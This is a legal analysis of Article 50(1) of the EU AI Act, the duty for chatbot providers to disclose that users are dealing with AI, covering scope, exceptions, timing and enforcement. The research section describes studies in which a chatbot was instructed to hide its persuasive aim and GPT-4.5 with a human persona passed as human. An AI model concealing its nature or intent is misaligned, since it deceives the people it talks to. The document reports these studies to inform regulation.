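# Does the EU AI Act require chatbots to disclose that they are AI? Article 50(1)

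## What Article 50(1) says and whom it binds

Article 50(1) of the EU AI Act requires chatbots to disclose that they are AI, unless this is obvious. The duty has applied since 2 August 2026. It also covers voice assistants, avatars and some robots, and it binds the organisations that provide these systems, not those that only use them.

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. As a regulation, it binds directly in every member state without national legislation. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties have taken effect in stages. Another regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended it in July 2026. The Act sorts AI systems by risk. It bans a few practices, sets detailed requirements for "high-risk" systems such as those that screen job applicants, and imposes transparency duties for systems that may mislead people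 about what they are seeing or whom they are talking to.

Article 50 contains four transparency duties, and people often confuse them. Paragraph 1 covers AI systems that interact with people, such as chatbots. Paragraph 2 requires AI-generated content to carry machine-readable marks so that software can detect it. Paragraph 3 covers emotion recognition and biometric categorisation, and paragraph 4 covers deepfakes and certain published texts. Even the European Commission's Q&A page, *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, attributes the chatbot duty to Article 50(2) in one answer and correctly to Article 50(1) in another.

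### The wording

Article 50(1) opens with "Providers shall ensure", so the duty falls on providers. The Act defines a provider as any person, company, public authority or other body that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market or puts it into service under its own name or trademark (Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026, a law firm's consolidation of the amended Act). The definition covers systems offered free of charge. It also covers providers outside the EU, so a Californian company that puts a chatbot on the EU market has the same duty as one in Lyon. The Act exempts much free and open-source AI from its rules, but not from Article 50.

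A deployer is any person or body that uses an AI system under its own authority, other than for personal, non-professional purposes. Article 50(1) places no duty on deployers, although paragraphs 3 and 4 do. A city council that builds a chatbot for its own website and runs it under its own name is both provider and deployer.

Article 50(1) covers AI systems "intended to interact directly with natural persons", meaning human beings rather than companies. Providers must ensure that these systems are designed and developed so that the people concerned are "informed that they are interacting with an AI system". The duty does not apply where it is obvious to a "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect" person that they are dealing with AI, and a second sentence exempts certain systems used against crime.

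Article 50(1) requires the provider to build a system that informs people they are dealing with an AI; it does not require anyone to send a notice. According to the European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), the provider must have the disclosure mechanism in place by the time it puts the system on the market or into service. The notice must appear at the latest at the first interaction and keep working for as long as the system is in use, whoever the deployer is. Thibau Duquin and Frederiek Fernhout of the law firm Stibbe, writing in Lexgo's *AI & Transparency series*, compare this to the rule in EU data protection law that privacy safeguards belong in a system's design. On that reading, a provider that markets a human-sounding voice assistant with no disclosure built in has already broken the rule, even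 if no customer has complained.

### Drafting history and purpose

The Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the rule in April 2021 as Article 52(1) of its draft Act. The core of the rule has hardly changed since. The draft already placed the duty on providers and framed it as a design requirement. It covered systems "intended to interact with natural persons", and the final text adds "directly".

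The "obvious" clause changed more. The 2021 draft required no notice where the use of AI was "obvious from the circumstances and the context of use", but did not specify to whom it had to be obvious. Under the final text, it must be obvious to a reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect person, taking into account the circumstances and context of use. A provider that relies on the exception therefore has to argue that such a person would recognise the AI in that setting. The Commission traces this standard to the "average consumer" of EU consumer law.

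Recital 132 gives the reason for the rule. Recitals are the numbered explanations at the start of an EU law, which guide its interpretation but impose no duties. Recital 132 refers to "specific risks of impersonation or deception" from systems that interact with people or generate content, whether or not those systems are high-risk. In its guidelines, the Commission reads the recital as having a broader aim of enabling people to make informed decisions about a system's outputs, avoid relying on it too much and adjust their trust accordingly.

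That is a reasonable extension, but it matters for people who already know that a chatbot is a machine, because they may still trust it too much. A notice does nothing for them if the rule exists only to prevent deception, but there is a case for reminding them if the rule also exists to keep trust in proportion.

### The status of the guidelines

Most of the detail on scope comes from the European Commission's guidelines, so their legal standing matters. The Commission published the *Draft of the guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations* (2026) on 8 May 2026 and took comments until 3 June. On 20 July it approved the content of the final text, document C(2026) 5054, but did not yet formally adopt it. The Commission explained in its *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026) that formal adoption would wait for the translations and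 that the guidelines would apply only from then on.

The European Commission adopted its *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) in November 2026, reportedly on the 5th. They appeared in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette, reportedly on the 12th. The Commission's web page for the guidelines was last updated on 5 November and offers the text in 23 languages. The duty applied for about three months before the guidelines formally did, but this did not change what providers had to do, because the duty comes from the Regulation.

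The adopted guidelines are not law either. The Commission calls them non-binding and leaves authoritative interpretation to the Court of Justice of the European Union, which has not yet ruled on Article 50(1). In *AI Act Articles 50(1) and 50(2) Transparency Obligations*, a commentary on the draft, the Irish law firm William Fry still expects national authorities to follow the guidelines closely and to have to justify any departure. It expects the same of the AI Office, the part of the Commission that directly supervises certain AI systems.

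### The four elements of scope

Paragraph 30 of the guidelines, in the text approved in July, divides the scope of Article 50(1) into four elements: there must be an AI system, it must be intended to interact, the interaction must be direct, and it must be with natural persons. If any element is missing, Article 50(1) does not require the provider to give notice.

Under the Act, an AI system must infer from its input how to generate an output such as a prediction, a recommendation or text. Out-of-office emails and rule-based quick replies do not do this, and the Commission excludes them. A support window that only gives fixed answers to menu choices seems to fall outside the definition for the same reason, even if the company calls it a chatbot.

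Interaction means a two-way exchange with "a genuine conversational or responsive character". The person can supply text, speech or physical actions, and the system's response depends on that input. Either side may start the exchange, and one prompt with one reply is enough. The definition covers customer-support chatbots, voice assistants, AI companions (chatbots designed for friendship or romance), robotic pets and social media bots. It excludes spam filters, recommender systems, face-recognition entry gates and automatic translation or transcription tools.

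The guidelines' distinction between interactive and excluded systems is not always easy to follow. They count a single prompt and reply as interaction, yet exclude "single-turn route-planning tools" without explaining the difference. They also include coding agents but exclude code auto-completion. Presumably this is because route planners and auto-complete functions respond to the user but do not converse, and nobody would mistake them for a person. However, that second reason belongs to the exception for obvious cases, not to the definition of interaction.

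The requirement that the interaction be direct has caused more trouble. When a human employee uses an AI tool to help draft replies to customers, the customer is dealing with the employee, and Article 50(1) does not apply. It is harder to say how much the employee must do for this to hold. The German lawyers' association, the Deutscher Anwaltverein, told the Commission in its *Stellungnahme zur Konsultation der EU-Kommission* (2026) that the draft left two situations unclear: a person who only picks from replies that the AI suggests, and a person who only monitors the AI's replies and can step in.

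The July text largely settles the case of a person who only monitors the chatbot. The Commission states that the mere possibility of human intervention should not be used to avoid the disclosure duty, so the duty still applies. When a person picks from the AI's suggested replies, whether it applies depends on whether they have "properly reviewed" the output and sent it as the customer's main counterpart. Duquin and Fernhout take this to mean that the employee must genuinely assess the suggestion, and that copying and pasting is not enough. If a chatbot handles the opening question and a human then takes over, the provider's duty still covers the part the AI handled.

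"Natural persons" includes professionals as well as consumers, and people who use the system on someone else's behalf. The requirement that a system interact with natural persons excludes industrial robots in closed production lines and machine-to-machine exchanges whose output is not meant to reach a person.

Even a system with all four elements can be exempt under one of the Act's general exclusions. Article 2(6) excludes systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research. The Commission gives the example of a study of whether people can tell an AI from a human in spoken conversation, which a notice would ruin. If the researchers also use the system for another purpose, the duty to disclose applies.

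### AI agents

An AI agent is a system that carries out tasks for someone with some independence, such as booking a table, answering letters or negotiating a purchase. The Act does not mention agents by name, but the Commission treats them as covered in paragraph 31 of its guidelines if they are "capable of interacting" with the people who instruct them or with others they encounter while carrying out a task. This includes agents that deal with people through other agents.

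Under the guidelines, an AI agent should disclose that it is artificial and on whose behalf it is acting. If the provider cannot tell in advance whether the agent will interact directly with people, it should build and instruct the agent to identify itself whenever such interaction is reasonably likely. The agent should also identify itself to its own user at each new interaction and at key steps, such as when it asks for authorisation or reports back.

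Duquin and Fernhout point out that "capable" goes beyond the literal text, which covers systems "intended" to interact with people. The Act's definitions support them. Article 3(12) defines a system's intended purpose as the use the provider specifies in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. The Act calls some uses outside that purpose "reasonably foreseeable misuse", a term that Article 50(1) does not use.

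The difference between the guidelines and the text of Article 50(1) is probably small for most agents on the market. A company that advertises an agent for making bookings or handling correspondence intends it to deal with people under either reading. The difference matters for an agent that is sold for, say, sorting files but also has access to an email account. Under the guidelines, its provider should prepare for the possibility that it will write to a stranger, while under the text alone the provider could argue that it has no obligation. Recital 132 supports the Commission's reading because its purpose is to prevent deception, and the stranger is equally deceived whatever uses the provider had in mind. The Court would have to decide whether that purpose justifies reading "intended" so broadly.

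The requirement to name the person represented has less support in the Act's text. Article 50(1) requires only that people be informed that they are interacting with an AI system. The Commission bases the additional disclosure on the need for transparency about "the delegation of authority and accountability", but cites no provision of the Act requiring it. The requirement also poses a practical difficulty, because the provider does not know at the design stage who will use the agent and can at most build it to pass on the name of whoever gives the instructions. A provider whose agents disclose that they are AI, but not whom they act for, departs from the guidelines but still has a good argument that it complies with the Act.

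## When no disclosure is required: obvious cases and law enforcement

Article 50(1) exempts providers from disclosure where it is obvious to people that they are dealing with AI, or where the law authorises the system for use against crime. The first exception matters more in practice because it could exempt most chatbots or almost none, depending on the meaning of "obvious". The European Commission reads the word strictly, some in the industry read it more broadly, and no court has ruled on it.

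### The strict reading

In paragraphs 42 to 45 of its guidelines, the European Commission expects a provider that relies on the exception for obvious cases to "assess and demonstrate" that its system qualifies. The provider first identifies its audience, which is the people it is targeting and anyone else reasonably likely to use the system. For a chatbot on an open website, that is the general public. The provider then assesses how well-informed, observant and circumspect an average member of that audience is, given their familiarity with AI and their language and culture. The Commission expects less of an audience that is likely to include children, elderly people or people with disabilities, and more of one that consists only of professionals.

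The provider then asks whether this average person would see that they are dealing with AI. Visible machinery or a robotic voice makes this more obvious, while a natural-sounding voice, a profile picture of a person or the ability to hold a personalised conversation makes it less obvious.

The Commission limits the exception for obvious cases to those where there is "almost no doubt left" for the average person in the audience. It reads the exception narrowly because it takes away a protection and because people find it increasingly hard to tell AI from a human. It adds that people who know chatbots exist may still not recognise one when it answers. The Commission also rules out the exception for systems open to the public when that public includes vulnerable people "for whom the interaction is less obvious".

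Most of this strictness is new. The draft that the European Commission (2026) published for consultation in May had the same two steps and much the same list of factors. But it contained neither the call for a restrictive reading nor the phrase "almost no doubt", and the presence of vulnerable users only lowered the level of awareness a provider could assume. The draft also exempted computer-controlled characters in video games generally, while the final text exempts them only in single-player games where it is clear that no other human can take part.

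The Commission did expand the list of exempt examples in other respects, adding workplace assistants for trained staff who know they are using AI, and AI in home appliances that only helps run the appliance. Even so, in *What the EU's final AI transparency guidelines mean for providers and deployers* (2026), the law firm Mishcon de Reya tells companies to pay close attention to how limited the exception now is.

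### The wider reading

*Transparency Obligations for All AI Systems* (Barata Mir, 2025), published on the website of the technology trade group CCIA before the guidelines came out, makes the fullest case for a wider exception. It calls the exception "broad" and describes obviousness as a "dynamic standard" that changes with technology and public familiarity with AI. Barata Mir argues that Article 50(1) exists to prevent deception, so the duty should not apply where there is clearly no risk of deception. Barata Mir would judge this from the interface, the type of user, the context and the output, since a very fast and comprehensive answer suggests a machine.

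A chatbot that qualifies for the exception at launch might not qualify after later updates, because the standard changes with technology. The public is getting used to chatbots, but chatbots are also getting better at sounding human, and a company can easily slow down a bot's replies to hide its speed. AFME's *Draft Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations* (2026), a response from a European banking association, raises the case of a voice assistant that sounds robotic at first and becomes more human-like with development.

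Other industry responses ask for less than Barata Mir does. ACT's *Stakeholder consultation on the draft Guidelines on the transparency requirements* (2026), from an association of app developers, states that European consumers widely understand that customer service uses conversational AI. But ACT still asks the Commission to accept a "help bot" or "chat with us" window together with an initial AI disclosure. EuroCommerce (2026), which represents retailers and wholesalers, wants the transparency duties across Article 50 to target situations with a genuine risk of misleading users. The software industry group BSA (2026) sought exemptions for certain business-to-business and professional uses, and the final guidelines partly meet this request in their treatment of a workplace assistant.

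The German Bar Association (Deutscher Anwaltverein) takes a position between the two in an earlier submission, *Stakeholder consultation on transparency requirements for certain AI systems under Article 50* (2025). If a website labels its chatbot "[company name] bot", the association thinks it is often obvious that the visitor is dealing with AI, but no longer obvious if minors are part of the target audience. It accepts that many users know Siri is an AI, but still considers the greeting "Hello, I am Siri" an inadequate notice because it is not clear.

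At its broadest, the wider reading means that the provider of a well-known AI assistant owes no notice, because anyone who opens the assistant knows what it is. The Act's wording does not rule out this argument. Barata Mir's reasoning leads towards it, but neither that paper nor the submissions from ACT and the German lawyers apply the wider reading to such an assistant.

### The average consumer

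Both readings rely on the same benchmark, which the European Commission traces to the "average consumer" of EU consumer law. The Court of Justice established that standard in *Gut Springenheide* (C-210/96), a 1998 case about whether the label on a box of eggs misled shoppers about the hens' feed. The German court that referred the case asked whether the test was an informed average consumer or a casual one, and the Court chose one who is reasonably well informed and reasonably observant and circumspect. It left the assessment to national courts, which may order a survey or an expert report if they find the question difficult.

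This history supports the wider reading, because the Court rejected a standard based on the inattentive shopper. A provider can argue that the law does not require a notice just for people who ignore the words "AI assistant" at the top of the page.

*Compass Banca* (C-646/22), decided in 2024, was an Italian case about a lender that sold insurance alongside personal loans. The Court of Justice kept the *Gut Springenheide* definition of the average consumer but held that it does not rule out that constraints such as cognitive biases may impair a person's decisions. By analogy, a reasonably observant person might respond to a chatbot with a friendly name and a human face as if it were human, even if a moment's thought would tell them otherwise. The judgment concerns commercial practices, not AI, so it is only an argument for the strict reading.

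The Commission's treatment of vulnerable users fits the text of Article 50(1) less well. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, the EU's main law against misleading selling, expressly adapts the benchmark to particular groups. If a practice targets a group, the benchmark is the average member of that group. A separate rule protects people who are especially vulnerable because of age, infirmity or credulity, where a trader could foresee that a practice would distort the behaviour of that group alone. Article 50(1) contains no comparable rule, only the general phrase "taking into account the circumstances and the context of use".

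Recital 132 mentions people who are vulnerable because of age or disability, but in a sentence about "implementing" the duty. The natural meaning is that a provider who must give a notice should write it so that these people can understand it. The recital also limits this to systems "intended to interact" with such groups. The Commission instead uses their vulnerability to decide whether a notice is required at all, and does so for any system they may access.

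Adjusting the benchmark to the audience is defensible because a system's users are part of its context. The outright bar is harder to defend because it replaces the average person with the least able user, and almost every public website has some visitors who are very young, very old or unfamiliar with AI. EU courts usually read exceptions narrowly, which favours the Commission, but they also avoid readings that leave an exception with no effect.

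The Commission's own examples suggest a milder bar, which applies only where some foreseeable users would really be in doubt. Children and elderly people use home appliances and play video games, yet the guidelines exempt some of the AI in both. For games, the Commission adds that the AI must be obvious to all users, including vulnerable ones. A provider can apparently still rely on the exception, then, if the AI is obvious to everyone.

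### What people recognise in practice

*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) provides some evidence on whether people can tell that they are talking to an AI. It reports a preregistered experiment with 1,500 UK adults, run in the last week of July 2026, just before Article 50 began to apply. Each participant gave an opinion on one of 60 policy issues, exchanged two to six rounds of messages with a chatbot that argued for the policy, and then gave an opinion again. One group saw no label, and another saw an "AI-generated" label before the chat and a banner throughout it. The third group saw the same label together with the chatbot's instructions, including the stance it would argue for and the order to conceal that it aimed to persuade.

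In every group, 98–99% of participants said afterwards that they had talked to an AI chatbot. That includes the group with no label, where almost 30% wrongly remembered seeing one. For adults using an ordinary text chatbot, this strongly supports the wider reading and arguably meets even the Commission's standard of "almost no doubt".

This experiment does not settle the matter for every chatbot. Nobody tried to pass the bot off as a person, and its polished, fact-filled style probably revealed that it was an AI, as Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest. The participants, none of them children, came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. They also answered the question after the conversation, so some may have worked it out only after a few replies. Article 50 requires people to know no later than the first interaction.

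*Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, a 2025 study by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California San Diego, suggests the opposite. Participants held five-minute text conversations with a human and an AI model at the same time, then decided which was the human. When the researchers told OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to adopt the persona of a particular kind of young person, participants picked it as the human 73% of the time. Without the persona, they picked it about 36% of the time.

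The two results are compatible because the systems had different instructions. People recognise a chatbot that behaves like a chatbot, but many fail to recognise one that its operator has designed to seem human, even when they are looking for the AI. Models have improved a good deal since GPT-4.5, so the persona result is more likely to understate the problem today than to exaggerate it. Whether a chatbot is obviously an AI therefore depends mainly on the provider's choices, such as the name, voice and persona. This supports both the Commission's point that general awareness of AI is not enough and Barata Mir's point that some chatbots deceive hardly anyone. Neither study tested phone calls, where the listener has only a voice to judge by.

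Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also measured whether the label made the chatbot less persuasive. On a 100-point scale, the chatbot moved opinions by 12.6 points without a label and by 13.1 with one. Their test ruled out an effect of the label larger than 3.7 points in either direction, and 97.8% of those who saw the label remembered it, so they had not missed it. When participants also saw the chatbot's instructions, the shift fell to 6.3 points. The researchers tested only one model, on issues they chose because people were open to persuasion on them, and they cannot say which part of the longer disclosure made the difference.

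These figures weaken the case for telling people what they already know. The Commission wants notices to help people adjust their trust, but here the notice left people as easy to persuade as before. The think tank interface likewise calls disclosure a useful first step that does not protect people enough, and it asked the Commission to acknowledge these limits. Providers still have the duty even if a notice has little effect, because the legal test is whether people would recognise the AI.

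### Three cases

A coding assistant sold only to professional developers is the easy case, because the two readings agree. The European Commission gives it as an example of obviousness because developers have no reasonable expectation of a human on the other end and can easily tell that the suggestions come from an AI. If the company opens a free version to school pupils, it must assess obviousness again for the new audience. The exemption also depends on who reads the output. Members of the public who report a bug may have no idea that the coding agent replying to them is an AI.

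A bank's helpdesk bot called "Anna", with a photograph of a smiling employee, needs a notice on either reading. The Commission treats a human profile picture as a factor against obviousness and lists helpdesk chatbots among the systems that must disclose where users may mistake their replies for a human's. Barata Mir's approach also requires a notice, because the name and photo create the risk of deception that the rule is meant to prevent. Renaming the bot "Bank assistant bot" and removing the photo would give the bank a much better argument for omitting the notice, although the German lawyers would still ask whether minors use it.

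The bank may have bought the bot from a software company and added the name and photo itself. AFME asked the Commission whether a deployer could also benefit from the exception. A bank that is only a deployer does not need it, because Article 50(1) places no duty on deployers. The duty falls on the software company. If it lets customers choose any name and face, it can hardly show in advance that users will find it obvious they are dealing with an AI. The safe course is to build in a notice that works whatever the customer chooses.

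A general-purpose assistant that anyone can open on the web is the hard case. The Commission does not list it as an obvious case, and the chatbots it lists as needing a notice are those embedded in other platforms and helpdesks, not assistants with their own well-known websites. Under the guidelines' general test, the provider should probably give a notice, because the audience includes children and people who know little about AI. But under the text of the Act, the provider has a plausible argument that a reasonably well-informed person who goes to a site advertising an AI assistant knows that an AI will answer. The experiment with UK adults supports that argument.

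Few providers have much reason to test the wider reading of the exception. Disclosure takes only a line of text, while relying on the exception means preparing evidence about the audience and defending it before an authority that will probably follow the guidelines. The wider reading is more useful as a defence when a notice was missing or unclear than as a reason to omit one.

### Systems used against crime

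The other exception covers AI systems that the law authorises to detect, prevent, investigate or prosecute crime, provided that appropriate safeguards protect other people's rights and freedoms. Disclosure would defeat the purpose of some of these systems, such as an AI that poses as a buyer of stolen goods. The European Commission gives the example of an "AI-undercover agent", and includes systems that investigators control and use to communicate with people who may be involved in crime.

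The authorisation can come from EU or national law. According to the guidelines, that law must clearly set out the purposes and circumstances of the permitted use and provide safeguards. The European Commission's May draft also required the law to specify the AI system. The final text drops this requirement, so a general power to conduct undercover investigations can be enough if it covers the use of AI.

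The safeguards may be the harder condition to meet. The German Bar Association considered how the parallel exception for deepfakes would apply to AI that generates synthetic content for undercover investigations. It thought a general authorisation might exist but saw no safeguards such as review by a judge, a list of eligible offences or a minimum degree of suspicion. If that is right, a police force with a general power but no such limits could not safely rely on the exception in Article 50(1) either, because that exception also requires safeguards.

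The Commission also changed its view of who can use the exception. In May it mentioned private actors such as security companies and financial institutions, provided the law authorised them. The final guidelines refer only to law enforcement and other public authorities. The Act does not limit the exception by type of user, so a bank authorised by national law to run decoy chatbots against fraudsters could still rely on the Act's text, but no longer on the guidelines.

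A police chatbot that takes crime reports from the public falls outside the exception because Article 50(1) expressly excludes systems "available for the public to report a criminal offence". Secrecy serves a purpose when the person using the chatbot is a suspect, but there is no reason to hide the AI from a victim reporting a burglary, who may want to know whether an officer is reading. The European Commission applies the same rule to fraud-reporting portals run by banks and to virtual assistants that take statements from witnesses. The rule applies even if human officers check the reports later.

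If a police force uses the same AI for undercover work and for answering general enquiries, the exception covers only the undercover work, and people making enquiries must still be told that they are dealing with AI. The exception also does not change the rules of criminal procedure on what the police must document and disclose to the defence, or on what evidence a court may admit.

### Consumer law

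A provider that is exempt from Article 50(1) because its chatbot is obviously an AI may still have to disclose this under consumer law. In paragraph 50 of the guidelines, the European Commission points to the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, which prohibits misleading consumers about a product's main characteristics, and the Consumer Rights Directive, which requires traders to describe those characteristics before a contract binds the consumer. For a subscription chatbot, an AI companion or a virtual coaching service, the use of AI "may qualify" as such a characteristic. If it does, a company that sells monthly coaching sessions would have to state on the order page that the coach is an AI, even if every customer would notice in the first session.

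Unlike Article 50(1), these duties bind the trader that sells the service, whether or not it is the AI system's provider, and they protect only consumers. Neither therefore applies to a coding assistant sold to software companies.

The Commission states that consumer law applies whether or not the AI is "obvious" under the AI Act. That is correct, but the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive has a similar exception. A trader inviting consumers to buy need not state a main characteristic that is "already apparent from the context", and the name "AI Coach" would probably make it apparent that a service uses AI. The Consumer Rights Directive has no such exception for distance contracts, which include online sales, so a trader selling an AI service on its website should describe it as one before the customer pays.

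## When the duty applies, and the claim that it was postponed

The duty began on 2 August 2026. People often get this date wrong, partly because the AI Act has two kinds of start date and partly because the EU postponed much of the Act a few days before the duty began.

### Entry into force and application

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its duties bind only from their dates of application. Article 113 sets 2 August 2026 as the general date and gives different dates for particular parts, such as the bans on certain AI practices, which have applied since 2 February 2025. Article 113 gives no separate date for Article 50, so Article 50 applies from 2 August 2026.

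A provider whose chatbot passed for a human in 2025 did not breach Article 50(1), although the provider may have broken consumer law. The belief that chatbots have had to disclose that they are AI since 2024 is one of two errors that come from confusing the two dates.

The other error is to say that the Act, or Article 50, "entered into force" in August 2026. Daws (2026) made it in *EU AI Act Article 50 transparency rules enter force*, the day after the duty began. Mätzler, a lawyer, also makes it in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, writing of a stage of the Act "coming into force 2 Aug." The error does little harm when the writer only means that a duty began that day, but it can lead readers to infer that the Act bound nobody before then, when the first bans had already applied for eighteen months.

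### What the Digital Omnibus postponed

The claim that the EU postponed the AI Act is largely true of the Act's most demanding rules. The European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI on 19 November 2025, as part of a wider package of changes to EU digital law. Lawmakers split the proposal from the package and fast-tracked it so that the new deadlines would take effect before 2 August 2026, according to *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, a summary by the law firm White & Case.

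According to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, negotiators had hoped to agree in late April but disagreed about the Act's list of products covered by EU safety law. They reached a provisional deal on 7 May 2026. Parliament adopted its position on 16 June, the Council followed on 29 June, and the two institutions signed the text on 8 July. It appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July, only six days before the old deadline.

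The Omnibus, formally the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed the main duties for high-risk systems. These duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used in areas such as recruitment, education and policing, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Lawmakers postponed them because technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up their authorities. They also softened the duty to train staff in using AI.

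The postponement also affected Article 50. Providers of generative AI systems already on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December 2026 to add machine-readable marks to their output. The Commission's proposal would have given them until February 2027. Anyone who heard that "the transparency rules" had a grace period could easily assume, wrongly, that it covered chatbot notices.

### What did not move

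The Omnibus did not change Article 50(1) or the date from which it applies. The grace period is in a new Article 111(4), which mentions only Article 50(2), and the European Commission confirms that the grace period covers only marking. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) warns organisations against treating the Omnibus as "a broad pause on AI regulation".

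Older chatbots had to comply with Article 50(1) on 2 August 2026, because lawmakers gave them no extra time. A provider might argue that the duty concerns how it designs a system, and that it designed its chatbot before the duty existed, but this argument is weak. Lawmakers gave older generative systems extra time to comply with Article 50(2), which would have been unnecessary if Article 50 did not apply to systems already on the market.

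A better argument applies to chatbots that are also high-risk, such as one that interviews and scores job applicants. For high-risk systems on the market before the high-risk duties begin, Article 111(2) applies "this Regulation" only if their design later changes significantly. The paragraph makes an exception for the Act's bans, but not for Article 50. Read literally, it would free the provider of an interview bot launched in 2025 from the duty to disclose until the bot's design changes significantly.

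That would be a strange result, because job applicants using the interview bot would have less protection than customers using a shoe shop's bot. It also conflicts with the Commission's statement that only marking has a grace period. White & Case likewise say that the delay for high-risk systems does not extend to the transparency duties. A court would probably look for a narrower reading, but none has ruled on the point, and a provider of such a chatbot would be unwise to rely on the broader one.

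The Omnibus did amend Article 50. Besides adding the grace period, it rewrote Article 50(7), on codes of practice for marking and labelling AI-generated content. The Commission assesses whether following these codes is enough to comply with paragraphs 2 and 4, and may set common rules if it is not. It no longer approves the codes through a binding legal act. These changes do not affect the notice that a chatbot must give.

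The table compares two versions of an example assistant that chats with users and generates images, one launched in March 2025 and the other in September 2026. The last row covers a ban that the Omnibus added to the Act.

| Duty | Launched March 2025 | Launched September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Inform users that they are dealing with AI (Article 50(1)) | 2 August 2026 | From launch |
| Put machine-readable marks on generated content (Article 50(2)) | 2 December 2026 | From launch |
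| Have adequate safeguards against generating intimate images of real people without their consent (Article 5) | 2 December 2026 | 2 December 2026 |

For four months, the provider of the older assistant had to tell users that they were dealing with AI but did not have to mark its images. That period has ended, and all three duties now apply to both versions.

### Who enforces the duty

National market surveillance authorities do most of the enforcement. The European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* lists their powers, which include inspecting a provider's documentation and source code, requesting corrections and imposing penalties. The European Parliament's Members' Research Service (2026) reports concerns that this decentralised model could make enforcement uneven. It contrasts the model with EU data protection law, which requires national authorities to cooperate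 on cross-border cases through a "one-stop shop".

The AI Office has sole responsibility for two kinds of systems. The first is systems built on a general-purpose AI model (one that can serve many different purposes) where the same company or group develops both the model and the system. Some of these systems are excepted, including some that banks and police forces provide. The second is systems that form all or part of a very large online platform or search engine designated under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms.

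The Commission calls the AI Office's role "limited", but it covers some of the best-known chatbots. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission has designated OpenAI's ChatGPT a very large online search engine, so ChatGPT falls into both groups. By contrast, a national authority normally supervises a helpdesk bot that a software company builds on another company's model.

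The European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU's own privacy regulator, enforces the rules when EU institutions use AI. It would therefore be responsible for a chatbot on the European Parliament's website.

### Complaints

Under Article 85, any person, company or association with grounds to think that a provider has infringed the Act can complain to the relevant market surveillance authority, even if they have not used the chatbot. The authority must take complaints into account in its work, but Article 85 does not guarantee an investigation or a decision.

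Complaints about systems that the AI Office supervises go through the European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool*. Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, says the tool accepts complaints in any official EU language, but not anonymous ones.

For other chatbots, people depend on their national authority, which may not exist yet. B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026) reported on 6 August that the Danish government had still not named a supervisor and that the country had no complaints route of its own. A Dane could therefore complain to the AI Office about ChatGPT, but had no Danish authority to complain to about a local shop's chatbot.

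### How many authorities are working

Member states had until 2 August 2025 to name their authorities, and many missed the deadline. As of 17 June 2026, nine had named both a market surveillance authority and a notifying authority, which oversees the bodies that certify high-risk systems, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu, which tracks the Act. Another twelve had named only one or had made announcements or draft laws, and six had named none.

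Only the market surveillance authority matters for Article 50(1). Some of those twelve states may have had one, so nine probably undercounts the states that had named the right body. But a state can name an authority without giving it staff or powers. In April 2026, the European Commission's list showed contact points for only eight states, three of them awaiting a final national decision.

By contrast, the law firm CMS writes in *There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU* that all member states complied with the duty to notify the Commission of their authorities. The figure of 2,000 presumably includes many existing product-safety and sector regulators. CMS also describes the German law appointing that country's main authority as a draft, so a member state can evidently notify the Commission of an authority before that authority is ready to act. On 1 September 2026,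 *Who Will Enforce the EU AI Act?* (Cabas Arráiz, 2026) still described member states as "actively structuring" their enforcement systems. It is unclear how many of them could handle a complaint about a chatbot in December 2026.

### Fines

A provider that breaches Article 50(1) can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover in the previous financial year, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized enterprises, the limit is the lower of the two amounts. The Omnibus extended this exception to "small mid-caps", companies that have recently outgrown that category.

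For a large company with a turnover of €2 billion, the maximum fine is €60 million, because 3% of its turnover is more than €15 million. For a small company with a turnover of €10 million, the maximum is the lower amount, which is 3% of turnover, or €300,000. Without the special rule, the small company's maximum would be €15 million, more than its annual turnover. 3% of turnover equals €15 million when turnover is €500 million.

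The ceiling of €35 million or 7% of turnover, which some accounts give as the maximum, applies to the practices the Act bans. For the company with a €2 billion turnover, it would be €140 million, more than twice the correct figure. The provider of the assistant in the table could face this higher ceiling if the assistant lacked safeguards against generating intimate images, but not for a missing notice.

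These are maximum amounts. Member states set their own penalty rules within them and may also provide for warnings and other non-monetary measures. Penalties must be proportionate as well as dissuasive, so a small firm that forgot a notice and quickly added it has little reason to expect the maximum.

### Enforcement so far

As of early December 2026, no fine, decision or investigation under Article 50(1) is publicly known. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) announced that the AI Office and national authorities had begun enforcing the Act on 2 August, but the first reported steps concern other duties. On 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, which, according to Mätzler, went to providers of general-purpose models. In November, Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026) reports, the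 Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details on recent safety incidents.

The AI Office must publish any decision that finds a breach or makes a company's promises binding, so a case that ended in such a decision should be public. An ongoing investigation might not be public, and a national authority could have contacted a provider without announcing it.

Limited resources may be one reason for the slow start. Uuk cites a *New York Times* report that staffing and budget constraints have hampered enforcement of the Act, and that the AI Office's safety unit has only about 40 people. The AI Office is therefore likely to prioritize dangerous capabilities in the most powerful models over missing chatbot notices.

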